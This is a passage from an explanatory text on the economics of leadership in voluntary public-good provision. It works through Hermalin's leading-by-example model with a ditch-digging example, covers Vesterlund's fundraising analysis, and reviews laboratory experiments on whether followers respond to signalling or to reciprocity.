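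A selfish leader therefore had some reason to avoid a very low gift, but could not expect much in return for a high one. The threat of punishment made the split less unequal, but carrying it out reduced the total. When Low led, pairs should in theory have given 15 tokens however little she gave, because High would make up the difference. They gave only 11.5 in the last five rounds, partly because so many Highs did not make up the difference.

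### A leader who pays for almost everything

Gächter and colleagues used the other half of their students to test the case in which the leader benefits so much more from contributions than the follower that she should make them all herself. They reduced Low's returns, so Low's standalone contribution was only 2 tokens. High would then earn 1,030 points if she gave nothing and Low gave 2, but 1,150 if she gave 15 herself.

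In this version, selfish players should behave the same way whoever goes first. High should give 15 tokens and earn 1,150 points, and Low should give nothing and earn 1,470. The actual averages were as follows.

| Who goes first | Total given | High gives | Low gives | High earns | Low earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 14.5 | 12.0 | 2.5 | 1,230 | 1,302 |
| Low | 14.4 | 10.2 | 4.2 | 1,321 | 1,219 |
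| High | 14.1 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 1,373 |

The total contribution was close to 15 in all three cases, but each player's share depended on the order of moves. When Low led, she gave about 4 tokens that the theory predicts she would keep. When High led, she contributed nearly all of the total, and in the last five rounds she earned 1,151 points, almost exactly the predicted amount.

The difference between punishments and rewards can explain this. When Low leads, the theory predicts that she will free ride, but High can punish her by refusing to contribute. Low may therefore contribute even if she is entirely selfish. When High leads, Low free rides as the follower. High has already chosen by then, so she cannot punish Low. High can get a fairer split only by giving less than 15 tokens and hoping that Low will add more than is in Low's own interest.

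Suppose High gives 10 tokens. If Low gives 5, High earns 1,400 points and Low earns 1,220. But Low would earn 1,300 by giving nothing, and High would then earn only 1,115. High needs Low to give up 80 points, and few followers were willing to make such a sacrifice. If High expects nothing from Low, she earns more by giving all 15 tokens.

This result also complicates Andreoni and colleagues' explanation of their best-shot game, which was that people accept an unequal outcome when sharing the cost would be wasteful. Sharing was not wasteful here, because High would have been better off and the split more equal if Low had given some of the 15 tokens. Yet the unequal outcome was common when High led. It seems to matter whether the worse-off person can change the outcome after the other has chosen.

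Both players earned more by following than by leading in this version, although in theory the order should not affect their earnings. Low earned 154 points more as a follower, and High earned 157 more. High did not gain from going first in either version. This makes it less likely that a keen member outside the laboratory would rush to commit to a small gift. When Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) let players choose when to give, the players tended to wait.

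### Larger groups and unequal wealth

The players in these experiments differed in how much they gained from the public good, but not in wealth. Followers might respond differently to a richer leader, since they may think she can more easily afford to contribute.

Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025), in *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, gave one member of each four-person group 76 tokens and the other three 48 each. First movers again did not fully exploit their position, and the richest member contributed more than the others whether she went first or last. But each project was a threshold public good that needed at least 132 tokens, so followers had a selfish reason to complete a project that the leader had started.

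A pair is also an unusually good setting for punishment, because if High refuses to contribute after Low gives nothing, Low is the only other person who suffers. In a group of four, a follower who holds back also hurts the other two followers, who may have done nothing wrong. She might also hope that one of them will contribute, or leave it to them to punish the leader. All this could make free riding safer for a leader in a larger group, but neither two-person experiment can measure these effects.

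Yu and Kocher tested leadership in groups of four with unequal returns. Contributions did not clearly differ from those in groups without a leader, whether the leader had a high or a low return. Followers with low returns also matched the contributions of high-return leaders less closely than high-return followers did, which suggests that members disagreed about what a fair contribution was. Because Yu and Kocher used the linear game, their experiment cannot show whether a leader in a larger group could leave the contributing to others.

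In both tests of Varian's model, the players also knew exactly what each unit of the public good was worth to both of them, so the follower could not learn anything about its value from the leader's contribution.

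## How can an informed leader persuade others by example?

In Hermalin's 1998 model, the informed leader would gain by exaggerating what she knows, so her followers judge by how hard she works. They end up working as hard as if they knew the truth, and she works harder than she would if they already knew it. The group therefore produces more than it would if everyone were fully informed.

Hermalin had in mind teams that share what they produce, so members contribute effort rather than money. Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, works through a version with three members, which fits the households on the lane. Suppose they decide to dig a drainage ditch themselves. Each hour of digging is worth θ (theta) pounds to the three households together, and each household gets a third. Only the retired engineer knows θ, which depends on the soil and the slope.

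An hour is worth the same whether it is the first or the fiftieth, so nobody has less reason to dig because the others have dug. This removes the crowding out that drives Varian's model. Digging gets more tiring as it goes on, and *e* hours cost the digger *e*²/2 pounds. A member who digs *e* hours therefore earns

(θ/3) × (total hours) − *e*²/2.

If everybody knew θ, each member would dig until the cost to her of another hour equalled her one-third share of the value it added, which happens after θ/3 hours. With θ = 12, each digs for 4 hours. The ditch is worth £144, so each household gets £48, or £40 after the £8 cost of its digging. The total surplus, meaning the value of the ditch minus everyone's costs, is £120, or 5θ²/6 in general.

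They would all be better off digging for longer. The surplus is largest, at £216, when each digs for 12 hours. But each stops after 4 hours because two thirds of the value of her next hour would go to her neighbours.

### Why her word is not enough

Suppose the engineer simply tells the others what θ is. If they believed her, each would dig for a number of hours equal to a third of the figure she named. Adding a pound to the figure would make the two of them dig two thirds of an hour more in total, without her having to dig any longer. She wants the ditch for the same reasons they do, but she also wants them to do more of the work, so she would name a high figure whatever the truth was. Sensible neighbours therefore ignore what she tells them.

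If the two neighbours cannot learn θ, they have to go by its average. Suppose any value between 0 and 24 is equally likely. The neighbours then dig for 4 hours each, however good the soil is, while the engineer digs for θ/3 hours out of sight. The surplus averages about £133, compared with £160 if all three knew θ, because the neighbours would then dig more when digging is worth more.

### How her digging reveals what she knows

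Now suppose the engineer digs on Saturday, and the others see how much she has done before they dig on Sunday. We can work out how long she digs by guessing that she follows a simple rule and then checking that she would want to keep to it.

Suppose the neighbours expect her to dig for *k*θ hours, where *k* is a number still to be found. If they see *x* hours of digging, they conclude that θ is *x*/*k*, and each digs for a third of that, or *x*/(3*k*) hours. The engineer therefore earns

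(θ/3) × (*x* + 2*x*/(3*k*)) − *x*²/2.

Another hour brings her a third of its own value, plus a third of the value of the extra digging it prompts. She stops when these together equal the cost of the next hour, which is *x*:

*x* = (θ/3) × (1 + 2/(3*k*)).

The neighbours' conclusion is correct only if *x* really is *k*θ. Putting *k*θ in place of *x*, dividing by θ and multiplying by *k* gives

*k*² = *k*/3 + 2/9.

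The only positive solution is *k* = 2/3. The engineer digs for 2θ/3 hours, twice as long as she would if everyone knew θ, and each neighbour digs for θ/3 hours. This outcome is a separating equilibrium, meaning that leaders with different information act differently, so followers can infer what each one knows. Zhou shows that the game has no other separating equilibrium.

In this equilibrium, each hour the engineer digs leads each neighbour to dig for another half hour. She gets a third of the value of two hours instead of one, so she is willing to dig for twice as long. The table shows what happens if she digs for 4 or 8 hours when θ is 6 or 12.

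| True θ | Engineer digs | Neighbours infer | Each neighbour digs | Engineer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 hours | 6 | 2 hours | £8 |
| 6 | 8 hours | 12 | 4 hours | £0 |
| 12 | 4 hours | 6 | 2 hours | £24 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 12 | 4 hours | £32 |

Digging for 8 hours instead of 4 costs the leader £24 more, whatever θ is. The extra hours bring her £16 when θ is 6 and £32 when θ is 12, so she works them only when θ is high.

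She has to do the work before her neighbours decide, because a promise to dig for 8 hours would not persuade them. Once they had done their share, she would rather stop after 4 hours, since her third of the value of another hour would not be worth the effort.

If θ is low, she might prefer to dig out of sight. Suppose the neighbours first assume that when they don't see her dig, θ is 12 on average. She would then show her work only if θ were above 16. But the neighbours can work this out, so when they don't see her dig, they infer that θ is below 16, with an average of 8. She then does better to show her work whenever θ is above about 10.7, and they lower their estimate again. This continues until hiding her work is as bad as admitting that θ is close to zero.

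### Why the group gains from her secret

With θ = 12, the three households now dig for 16 hours in total. The ditch is worth £192 and the digging costs £48, so the surplus is £144 (θ² in general), compared with £120 when everyone knows θ.

The neighbours dig for 4 hours in both cases. The whole gain comes from the engineer's extra 4 hours, which are worth £48 to the group and cost her £24. She would not dig them if the others already knew θ, because she would not need to persuade them. The group does better in this example when only she knows θ, because free riding leads members to dig too little and the need to persuade makes her dig more.

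The engineer earns £32 instead of £40, while each neighbour earns £56 instead of £40. If she had a certified soil survey, she would show it to them and go home after 4 hours. The group as a whole does better if no such survey exists.

Her neighbours could pay her to give up the survey. Zhou notes that fixed payments can change what each member earns without affecting how hard anyone works. With θ = 12, her secrecy gains the neighbours £32 in total and loses her £8, so they could compensate her and still be better off. They would need to agree on the payment before she learned θ, because haggling afterwards might reveal it.

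*How to share it out* (2017) describes a rule that gets more work out of a team without secrecy, by dividing the output according to a ranking of members' efforts, as in a contest. Under this rule, the leader shares what she knows and everyone then works the efficient amount. But the group needs a way to rank efforts that its members will accept, and three households that disagree about who dug hardest may not have one.

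### When the leader has more or less at stake

So far each household has had a third of the benefit. Let the leader's share be *s* instead, and let the followers divide the rest equally. Each follower digs for her own share times θ, so together they dig for (1 − *s*)θ hours. The same reasoning as before gives

*k* = [*s* + √(4*s* − 3*s*²)]/2.

The table uses this formula for a group of three with θ = 12.

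| Leader's share | Leader digs (hours) | Leader digs if all know θ | Each follower digs | Surplus | Surplus if all know θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | £142 | £114 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | £147 | £118 |
| 33.3% | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | £144 | £120 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 6.0 | 3.0 | £132 | £117 |
| 80% | 11.6 | 9.6 | 1.2 | £99 | £96 |

A leader with a larger share of the benefit digs for longer, but the group gains less from her secret. A leader with 80% of the benefit would dig for nearly ten hours even if she didn't need to persuade anyone, and her followers have too little at stake to do much whatever they believe. When the leader has a 20% share, the need to persuade raises her digging time from 2.4 hours to 6.1.

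Total hours are highest when the leader gets exactly a third of the benefit, but the surplus is highest when she gets about 21.5%, because the work is then spread more evenly and nobody digs as many of the most tiring hours.

Hermalin worked out how best to divide the output of a team of any size when all the followers get equal shares. With the cost of effort used here, the leader's best share is a third in a team of two and about 16% in a team of six, both less than an equal split. In teams of seven or more, it is more than an equal split. Her best share never falls much below 13%, because an equal share of a very large team's output would give her almost no reason to work.

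The households on the lane don't choose these shares, which depend on how much each one uses the ditch. Suppose one household gets half the benefit and the other two get a quarter each. When θ is 12, the surplus is £132 if the household with the most at stake has the information and leads, and about £145 if one of the others does, although the total hours are nearly the same. The household with the most at stake already has a strong reason to dig, so the group does better when a different household has to persuade the others by digging.

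The keenest member would rather follow than lead, because in this example she earns about £77 as a follower and £47 as the leader. Whatever her share, the informed member earns less by leading than she would if everyone knew θ. This is the reverse of Varian's model, where the leader goes first in order to leave the contributing to others.

### Giving something up instead

A leader can also prove what she knows by giving up part of her earnings, which Hermalin called leading by sacrifice. *Leadership in Teams* tests both leading by example and leading by sacrifice in the laboratory, and treats sacrifice as a second costly way to communicate.

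Suppose nobody can see how long the engineer digs, but she can give her neighbours money before they start. For each extra pound they believe θ to be, they dig for another two thirds of an hour between them, which is worth 2θ/9 to her. To stop her exaggerating θ, they must require a gift that rises at the same rate. If the gift is zero when θ is zero, it is θ²/9 in general, or £16 when θ is 12.

Having made the gift, she digs for 4 hours out of sight. The outcomes with θ = 12 are as follows.

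| How the neighbours learn θ | Engineer earns | Each neighbour earns | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows it already | £40 | £40 | £120 |
| The engineer digs first | £32 | £56 | £144 |
| The engineer gives them money | £24 | £48 | £120 |

All three earn more when she leads by example, because her extra hours of work improve the ditch, whereas a gift of money only moves wealth between households. If she burned the £16 instead of giving it away, the surplus would fall to £104.

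Working also lets an engineer with good news distinguish herself from one with bad news while giving up less than she would by sacrificing money. A pound she sacrifices is a pound lost whatever θ is, but she gets back more from an hour of digging when θ is high. If she could do both, she would choose work alone. Sacrifice is more useful when her followers cannot see or measure her work, as when her main job is to make telephone calls.

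### When contributions replace one another

In the ditch example, the leader's extra work gave followers no reason to work less. With a charity or a failing pipe, it often does. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, points out that this difference matters a great deal when applying Hermalin's result to public goods. If the leader can commit to a single gift, a charity will often do better by not announcing it, even though only she knows what the charity is worth.

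An example with two neighbours shows how the benefit can disappear. Suppose the engineer and the nurse each value a repair of size *G* at θ ln *G*, in hundreds of pounds, so each would pay θ if she were alone. The engineer knows θ, but the nurse knows only that it is at least 5. After seeing the engineer's gift, the nurse tops up the total to her new estimate of θ.

In the separating equilibrium, the engineer gives θ − 5 and the nurse gives 5. If θ is 20, the engineer gives 15 and the total is 20. She does not give 16, because the nurse would then think θ was 21, and the extra repair would be worth slightly less to the engineer than the extra hundred pounds.

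The total would also have been 20 if they had contributed in sealed envelopes. If both had known θ and the engineer had gone first, she would have given nothing and left the nurse to pay all 20. The engineer's private knowledge stops her from free riding, which changes who pays for the repair but not its size.

Vesterlund found a case in which announcing the first gift raises the total. Varian's model requires a donor's first gift to be final, but she doubts that it usually is, since a charity is unlikely to refuse a second gift. If the donor can give more later, announcing her first gift does not by itself change the total, so charities must have some other reason to announce it.

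In one model, a charity is either useful or useless, with equal probability, and only its fundraiser knows which. The first of two donors can pay to find out. Announcing gifts does not prove that the charity is useful, because the fundraiser for a useless charity would announce them too. The first donor therefore has to persuade the second through the size of their gift.

Suppose each of two donors has £90, and her wellbeing is the square root of what she keeps plus, if the charity is useful, the square root of the total given. If both knew that it was useful, each would give £30 and the total would be £60. Now suppose that neither donor knows whether it is useful, and that investigating would cost the first donor £20.

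A first gift of £30 would not persuade the second donor, because if it did, the first donor would do better to save the £20 cost of investigating and give the £30 blindly. If persuading the second donor requires a larger gift, she has more reason to investigate, since she would waste more on a useless charity. In one equilibrium of this example, she investigates and gives £47 if the charity is useful. The second donor then believes it is useful and adds £21.50, for a total of £68.50.

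Vesterlund shows that a good charity can raise more when donors start out not knowing how good it is than when they all know. The second donor still gives less than the £30 she would have given if both had known, so crowding out remains, but the first donor gives enough extra to outweigh this reduction. There are other equilibria, and this one requires the second donor to take a smaller first gift as a bad sign about the charity's quality.

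A charity can use a large donor's money as an outright first gift or to match what others give. Krasteva and Saboury (2018), in *Informative fundraising*, later argued that donors may also learn about the charity's quality from this choice.

### Passing information down a line

In Hermalin's model, all the followers watch the same leader. Zhou asked whether the group would do better if some followers watched other followers. Suppose the engineer digs on Friday, the nurse sees her work and digs on Saturday, and the owner of the large house sees only the nurse's work and digs on Sunday.

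The nurse now also has someone to persuade, so she digs for longer, which gives the engineer more reason to persuade her. With equal shares and θ = 12, the engineer digs for 8.8 hours, the nurse for 6.5 and the owner for 4. The surplus rises from £144 to about £164. The engineer earns £38 instead of £32, close to the £40 she would earn if everyone knew θ.

The owner must not see what the engineer did, or the nurse would have nothing to tell the owner and would go back to 4 hours. Zhou proves that a single line of this kind is the best arrangement for a team of any size, provided the team divides the output optimally. Members who act earlier should get smaller shares because they already have more people to persuade.

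Zhou suggests that charities could raise more by asking donors one at a time without revealing the full list of earlier gifts. This advice is riskier than it sounds because it comes from a model in which one person's contribution never reduces another's reason to give. The example of the engineer and the nurse shows how much can change without that assumption.

### Keeping the details from followers

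The engineer's hours reveal θ exactly, but a group can sometimes do even better if its leader reveals less. *Leadership based on asymmetric information* (Komai and Stegeman, 2010) studied how leaders emerge in groups whose members have different information. A simple example shows why a group might want only one member to be informed.

Suppose each of three households can either do one day's work or stay at home. A day's work costs the household that does it £40 and is worth between £0 and £240 to the three together, with every value equally likely. The group gains from a day's work if it is worth more than £40. But each household gets only a third of the value, so if they all knew the value, they would work only when it was more than £120.

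Now suppose only the engineer knows what a day's work is worth, and the others work only if she does. Her decision determines whether the group does three days' work or none. Her third of three days' work is worth as much as one full day's work, so she works whenever a day's work is worth more than £40. When her neighbours see her working, they know only that a day's work is worth between £40 and £240. The average is £140, and a third of that is about £47, which is more than £40, so they expect to gain by joining her.

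All three therefore work exactly when the group would want them to. If someone told the neighbours the precise value, they would stay at home whenever it was between £40 and £120, and the group would be worse off. The arrangement depends on the average value being high enough. If the value could never be more than £180, the neighbours would expect only about £37 each from a day's work and would not follow.

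### Leaders who have to find out

Someone has to pay for the leader's knowledge. If the engineer must pay for a soil test, she compares its price with her own expected gain, which is only part of the test's value to the group.

Suppose again that θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 24. Without a test, the leader's best estimate is 12, and she digs for 8 hours. With a test, she can dig more when θ is high and less when it is low, and so can the neighbours who learn from her. With equal shares, the test raises the average surplus by £48, from £144 to £192. Her own earnings rise by less than £11, so she would not pay £20 for the test.

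Zhou finds that leaders generally acquire too little information for this reason. A larger share of the benefit makes the leader more willing to pay for it. The test would be worth nearly £16 to her if she received half the benefit, but less than £7 with the 21.5% share that otherwise works best in a team of three. A group may therefore have to choose between a leader with enough at stake to learn the truth and one whose example adds most once she knows it.

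### Reading the leader's motives

The neighbours can work out θ from the engineer's hours only if they know how much effort those hours take her and how much she benefits from the ditch. Suppose digging takes her half as much effort as it takes them, perhaps because she owns a small digger. When θ is 12, she works for about 13 hours instead of 8. The neighbours allow for this and conclude that θ is 12, so each still digs for 4 hours.

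If she worked for only 8 hours, they would take θ to be about 7, not 12. A given contribution is weaker evidence when it is easier for the leader to make. The same is true of money from a rich leader, who can spare it more easily. She may well give more than a poorer leader would, but in Hermalin's model her wealth alone does not make the followers give more.

The neighbours also have to allow for any private benefit to the engineer. Suppose the ditch also drains her own field, so that she gets half of θ from each hour of digging while each neighbour still gets a third. If they know about the field, they take 8 hours of digging to mean that θ is about 9. If they don't, they take it to mean that θ is 12, although she would then dig for 8 hours when θ was only 8. If the ditch drained nothing but her field, they would learn nothing from her digging about what the ditch was worth to them.

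*Leading the Ignorant* suggests that the best leader of a mixed group may be an average member, because her incentives represent everyone else's. This is good advice when followers cannot tell how the leader's interests differ from theirs. If they can tell, they can correct for the difference, and a leader with an unusually small stake may do better, as in the example of the household with a quarter of the benefit.

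A second informed leader does not necessarily help. Zhou considers two informed members who work at the same time while a third member watches. If the leaders' efforts imply different values of θ, the follower believes the lower one, so neither leader can raise the follower's estimate by working harder alone. With θ = 12, both leaders may dig for only 4 hours, and the surplus is £120, no better than if everyone had known θ. In the best equilibrium, both dig for about 6.5 hours and the surplus is about £153. Neither leader digs for less because that would lower the follower's estimate.

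All these results assume that followers draw the right conclusion from a single act. A leader who works with the same people for years can also build a reputation. *Leading for the long term* (2007) extends Hermalin's model to repeated play, where followers can judge a leader by her past actions.

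## Do followers respond to information or to reciprocity?

Suppose the retired engineer puts £300 towards the pipe, and the nurse sees this on the sheet and puts in £300 too. She may have concluded that the repair is worth the money, since the engineer would know. Or she may want to return the engineer's generosity. She gives the same amount either way, so observing what people on the lane give won't tell us her reason.

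An experimenter can separate information from reciprocity by telling the nurse what the repair is worth before she reads the sheet. She then learns nothing about the pipe from the engineer's gift, so if she still copies it, she has some other reason.

### An experiment with and without a secret

*Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) used this method with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played in pairs of one leader and one follower, who each chose whether to contribute. A player who didn't contribute kept 40 pence. A contribution paid both players the same amount, either 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability.

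When a contribution returns 60 pence to each player, contributing is in a player's own interest whatever the other does. When it returns 0, nobody gains from it. The difficult case is 30 pence, where a contributor gives up 40 pence to get 30 back, but her partner also gets 30, so the pair gains 20.

If both players know the return and care only about money, they contribute only when it is 60 pence, whoever goes first. If only the leader knows the return and they choose at the same time, the follower expects the average return of 30 pence, so she keeps her 40 pence.

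This changes when the follower can see the leader's choice. Suppose the leader contributes when the return is 30 or 60 pence. A follower who sees a contribution then expects an average return of 45 pence, so she contributes too. This gives the leader a reason to contribute when the return is 30 pence, because she ends up with 60 pence instead of 40. She has no reason to contribute when the return is 0, because both players would end up with nothing. Selfish players therefore contribute exactly when the pair gains from it.

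A follower who likes to return favours would also copy the leader, but she would do so whether or not the leader knew something she didn't. Potters and colleagues therefore ran four versions of the game. Each had four sessions of 12 students, who kept the same role for 18 rounds and changed partners after every round. All sessions used the same set of returns.

| Who knows the return | Who chooses first | Leaders contributing at 30p | Followers contributing at 30p | Contributions per session, at all returns (maximum 216) |
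|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader only | Both at once | 15% | 29% | 77 |
| Leader only | Leader | 75% | 64% | 117 |
| Both | Both at once | 16% | 27% | 87 |
| Both | Leader | 27% | 9% | 81 |

When only the leader knew the return, going first raised total contributions by about half. Each of the four sessions in which followers saw the leader's choice had more contributions than any of the four in which they didn't. Followers copied a contribution 81% of the time and a refusal 92% of the time. Average earnings rose from £10.10 to £11.70 for leaders and from £10.40 to £12.30 for followers.

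The players needed little practice. In the first round, leaders who saw a return of 30 pence contributed 75% of the time, and followers copied 69% of contributions. Potters and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on firms entering a market, in which players at first ignored what their choices revealed and learned only through repetition.

When both players knew the return, going first did not raise the total. It was slightly lower, but the difference could easily be chance.

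Followers did reciprocate in this version. At 30 pence, a third of them contributed after the leader did, although it cost them 10 pence, and none contributed when the leader refused. But most leaders kept their money. Contributing also cost a leader 10 pence, and a follower's contribution brought her 30, so with one follower in three responding, she could expect only to break even.

Leaders who refused to contribute set a bad example. When the players chose at the same time, 27% of followers contributed at 30 pence, perhaps hoping that their partners would do the same. When the leader went first, nearly three quarters of followers saw their leader refuse, and all of those followers refused too.

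A few followers matched a leader's refusal to contribute even at their own expense. At 60 pence, leaders did not contribute in ten of 140 games. In four of those ten, the follower also refused, giving up 20 pence so that the leader would get 40 pence instead of 100.

Potters and colleagues conclude that leading worked in their experiment mainly because the leader's contribution signalled what she knew. The copying rates support this conclusion. When followers knew the return was 30 pence, only a third copied a contribution. When only the leader knew the return, four fifths did, although a follower who learned nothing from her would have expected the same 30 pence. Reciprocity may still have helped, because copying a contribution earned uninformed followers only about 5 pence more than keeping their money, and a small wish to be fair would also have favoured copying.

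The experiment gives weaker support to the idea from Hermalin's model that a group can do better when only its leader is informed. When the leader went first, pairs contributed much more if only she knew the return, but they did not clearly earn more. Uninformed followers sometimes kept their money when the return was 60 pence, which cost the pair 80 pence each time, while a contribution when the return was 30 pence gained the pair only 20 pence.

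### A team experiment with the opposite result

Meidinger and Villeval tested Hermalin's model in *Leadership in Teams* and found that when the follower could see the leader's effort, leadership worked more through reciprocity than through signalling.

Potters and colleagues suggest that the games explain the difference. Theirs has one equilibrium, in which the pair earns as much as possible and both players earn the same on average. Meidinger and Villeval's game is more complicated and has several equilibria, all inefficient and unequal. A follower may then be unsure what to infer from the leader's effort. Even if she understands it, she may dislike how the equilibrium divides the earnings.

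Meidinger and Villeval's players also interacted repeatedly, which gave them more opportunity to reciprocate. A follower may work hard in one round so that the leader will work hard in the next. Some of what looks like gratitude could therefore be self-interest. Potters and colleagues largely removed this motive by changing players' partners and keeping everyone anonymous.

Leading by sacrifice, the other method in Hermalin's theory, worked as a truthful signal in their experiment only when the money the leader gave up was lost, not when it went to the follower. *Leadership by Signaling in Teams*, a later paper from the same project, also reports that leaders did not use payments to the follower as a truthful signal.

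One possible reason is that a payment to the follower is also a kindness. A leader with bad news might pay the follower in the hope of getting extra effort in return, so the follower can't infer much from the payment. Throwing money away benefits nobody, so the obvious reason to do it is to prove that the news is good.

### Leading when there is nothing to learn

In the standard linear game, a leader has nothing to reveal about the good. Eisenkopf and Kölpin still found that contributions rose by 11 to 13 points in such games, which conflicts with Potters and colleagues' finding of no effect when both players were informed.

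Eisenkopf and Kölpin compared 190 groups that had a leader with 179 that did not. Members of leaderless groups contributed 38% of their endowments on average, and members of groups with a leader contributed 51%. The second average includes groups from three studies that had no leaderless groups.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin included only studies in which groups stayed together for the whole experiment, usually for 10 to 20 rounds. This may explain much of the disagreement. A leader in a lasting group can benefit later from the habits she starts, and her followers have a reason to keep her giving. Neither has much to gain when partners keep changing. But the games also differ in other ways. For example, members of these larger groups could give part of their endowment, while Potters and colleagues' players had to contribute everything or nothing.

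The leader's effect lasted. Contributions in public goods games usually fall over the rounds, and leaderless groups lost about one percentage point per round. Groups with a leader lost about half a point less. This slower decline depends on a single study, but without that study the two kinds of group decline at similar rates, so the leader's advantage persists.

The leader's effect was smaller in larger groups. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader raises contributions by about 17 points in a group of three, 11 in a group of four and almost nothing in a group of six. The last figure is uncertain because only two of the studies had groups of six. Those groups contributed about 70% of their endowments even without a leader, so a leader had less room to raise contributions. Few experimenters deliberately vary group size, and those who use larger groups typically also lower the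 return on contributions.

Eichenseer's figure for how closely followers match the leader is 79%. The ratio in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data is almost the same, at 80%, since followers gave 48% of their endowments and leaders gave 60%. The two reviews probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

Eichenseer also found that leading works less well when the role rotates frequently among members. Similarly, Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimated that contributions were 13 to 17 points lower in groups that changed leaders.

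In one study, leaders were more effective when they could reward or punish followers. Gürerk and colleagues (2018) found that rewards and punishments raised contributions more than an example did, and that adding an example to either did not raise them further. A leader with such powers may therefore have little need to contribute first.

### What leading costs the leader

Every group member in a linear game gets the same amount from the group account, so members who give more earn less. Leaders give more than followers and therefore earn less, which Eisenkopf and Kölpin call the "leader's curse".

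We can estimate its size by putting their average contributions into the standard game, with four members, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4.

| | Tokens given | Tokens earned |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a leaderless group | 7.6 | 24.5 |
| Leader | 11.9 | 24.3 |
| Follower | 9.6 | 26.7 |

The figures are rough because the averages come from games with different rules. They suggest that followers get nearly all the benefit of having a leader, while the leader is about as well off as she would have been without the role.

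A leader can easily earn less than her followers and still be better off than if she had kept everything, so her lower earnings don't mean that she should give less. In the pooled data, each extra token from the leader goes with about 0.7 extra tokens from each follower. If her gift causes all of that increase, one token from her brings in about two more from three followers, and she gets back roughly 1.2 tokens. The true return is probably lower, since leaders may also give more in groups that have already been generous.

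### Why some leaders make no difference

Gächter and Renner (2018), in *Leaders as role models and ‘belief managers’ in social dilemmas*, studied what followers expect of one another. An earlier version, *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2014), describes the design. At the University of Erfurt, 96 students played the standard game for ten rounds in fixed groups, 12 with a randomly chosen leader and 12 without. In each round, the researchers also asked members how much they expected others to give and paid them for accurate guesses.

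Having a leader did not raise contributions. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, members of leaderless groups gave 51% of their tokens on average. In groups with a leader, leaders gave 54% and followers gave 46%, for an average of 48%. These figures imply that leaders earned about 24.6 tokens a round, excluding payments for accurate guesses, compared with 26.1 for members of leaderless groups. Followers earned 26.2, so they gained almost nothing from the leader's larger contribution.

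In the first round, the leader's contribution strongly influenced what followers expected from one another and what they gave. In later rounds, followers paid more attention to one another's past contributions than to the leader's current one. A leader who gave little at first therefore found it hard to undo the effect by giving more later.

Gächter and Renner also found that people with the same expectations contributed the same amount whether or not they had a leader. This suggests that a leader's example works largely by changing what followers expect from each other. A follower in the linear game therefore does learn from the leader's contribution, but about the other members rather than about the good. This could not happen in Potters and colleagues' experiment, because each leader had only one follower. That may be another reason why going first achieved so little there when both players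 knew the return from the good.

According to Eisenkopf and Kölpin, the leaders in Gächter and Renner's study behaved almost perfectly like conditional cooperators, giving about as much as they thought their followers would give. Because followers usually give less than the leader, a leader who starts with a high contribution may give less later.

Suppose followers always give 79% of what the leader gives, and the leader gives whatever the followers gave in the previous round. If she gives 20 tokens in the first round, she gives 15.8 in the second, 12.5 in the third and 9.9 in the fourth. Her contribution has fallen by about half, although nobody set out to free ride.

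Most groups do much better than this. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data, leaders did not cut their contributions faster than followers did, and they kept giving about 10 percentage points more. Leaders cutting back to match their followers can explain why leading fails in some experiments, but the average leader seems willing to accept giving more.

### Why fairness makes people follow

Economists often explain conditional cooperation by inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal earnings. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, a person loses some satisfaction when she earns more than others, and at least as much when she earns less. Potters and colleagues use inequality aversion to show how a leader's example could influence followers even without hidden information, as do Eisenkopf and Kölpin.

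In the game with a known return of 30 pence, if the leader has contributed and the follower does too, both get 60 pence. If the follower keeps her money instead, she gets 70 pence and the leader gets 30. She is then 10 pence richer than if she had contributed, but 40 pence ahead of the leader. If each penny of that lead bothers her as much as losing a quarter of a penny, she is indifferent between the two choices. If it bothers her more, she contributes.

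A leader who expects the follower to reciprocate will contribute even if she is entirely selfish, because 60 pence is better than 40. When the players choose at the same time, both have to care about fairness and trust the other to contribute, because a player who expects the other to refuse does better to refuse too. When the leader goes first, the follower no longer has to trust her to contribute.

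If followers copied a contribution at 30 pence out of fairness, about a third of them cared enough about fairness to do it. The leader breaks even when one third of followers copy, so the group needed only a few more such people for the leader to profit.

In a larger group, a follower also has to think about the other followers. Suppose four members each give all or none of their 20 tokens, with a return of 0.4, and a fair-minded member feels each token of the average gap between her and the others, in either direction, as a loss of 0.8 tokens. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's model then implies that she contributes only if she expects, on average, fewer than 0.375 free riders among the other three.

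Without a leader, a player is unsure about all three other members, so she contributes only if each has less than a 12.5% chance of free riding. If she follows a leader who has contributed, she is unsure about only two, and the limit rises to nearly 19%. If the leader keeps her tokens, the follower knows of one free rider, which is enough to make her keep hers too.

This reassurance matters less in a larger group. The leader settles a follower's doubts about one of three other members in a group of four, but only one of five in a group of six. That fits Eisenkopf and Kölpin's finding that followers match the leader less closely as the group grows.

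The model also explains why a sensible leader may accept the leader's curse. If she gives 20 tokens and two of her three followers do the same, she earns 24 tokens while the free rider earns 44. She may well resent the difference, but if nobody would have contributed without her, she would have earned only 20. She therefore still gains by leading unless her resentment outweighs the extra 4 tokens.

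Eisenkopf and Kölpin point out that the linear game can't show whether followers are reacting to unequal earnings or to the leader's intentions. Inequality aversion can explain only a reaction to earnings. Followers in Andreoni and colleagues' best-shot game accepted the same unequal earnings more readily, so intentions probably matter as well.

### Disliking differences in effort

Huck and Rey-Biel offer another account in *Endogenous Leadership in Teams*. They show that leading by example benefits the whole team when its members are conformists, meaning that they dislike working more or less than each other.

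For example, two neighbours are digging a ditch, and each hour of digging is worth £5 to each of them. As in the earlier ditch example, *e* hours of digging cost the digger *e*²/2 pounds. If one digs *d* hours more than the other, both feel uncomfortable, which costs each of them another *d*²/2 pounds.

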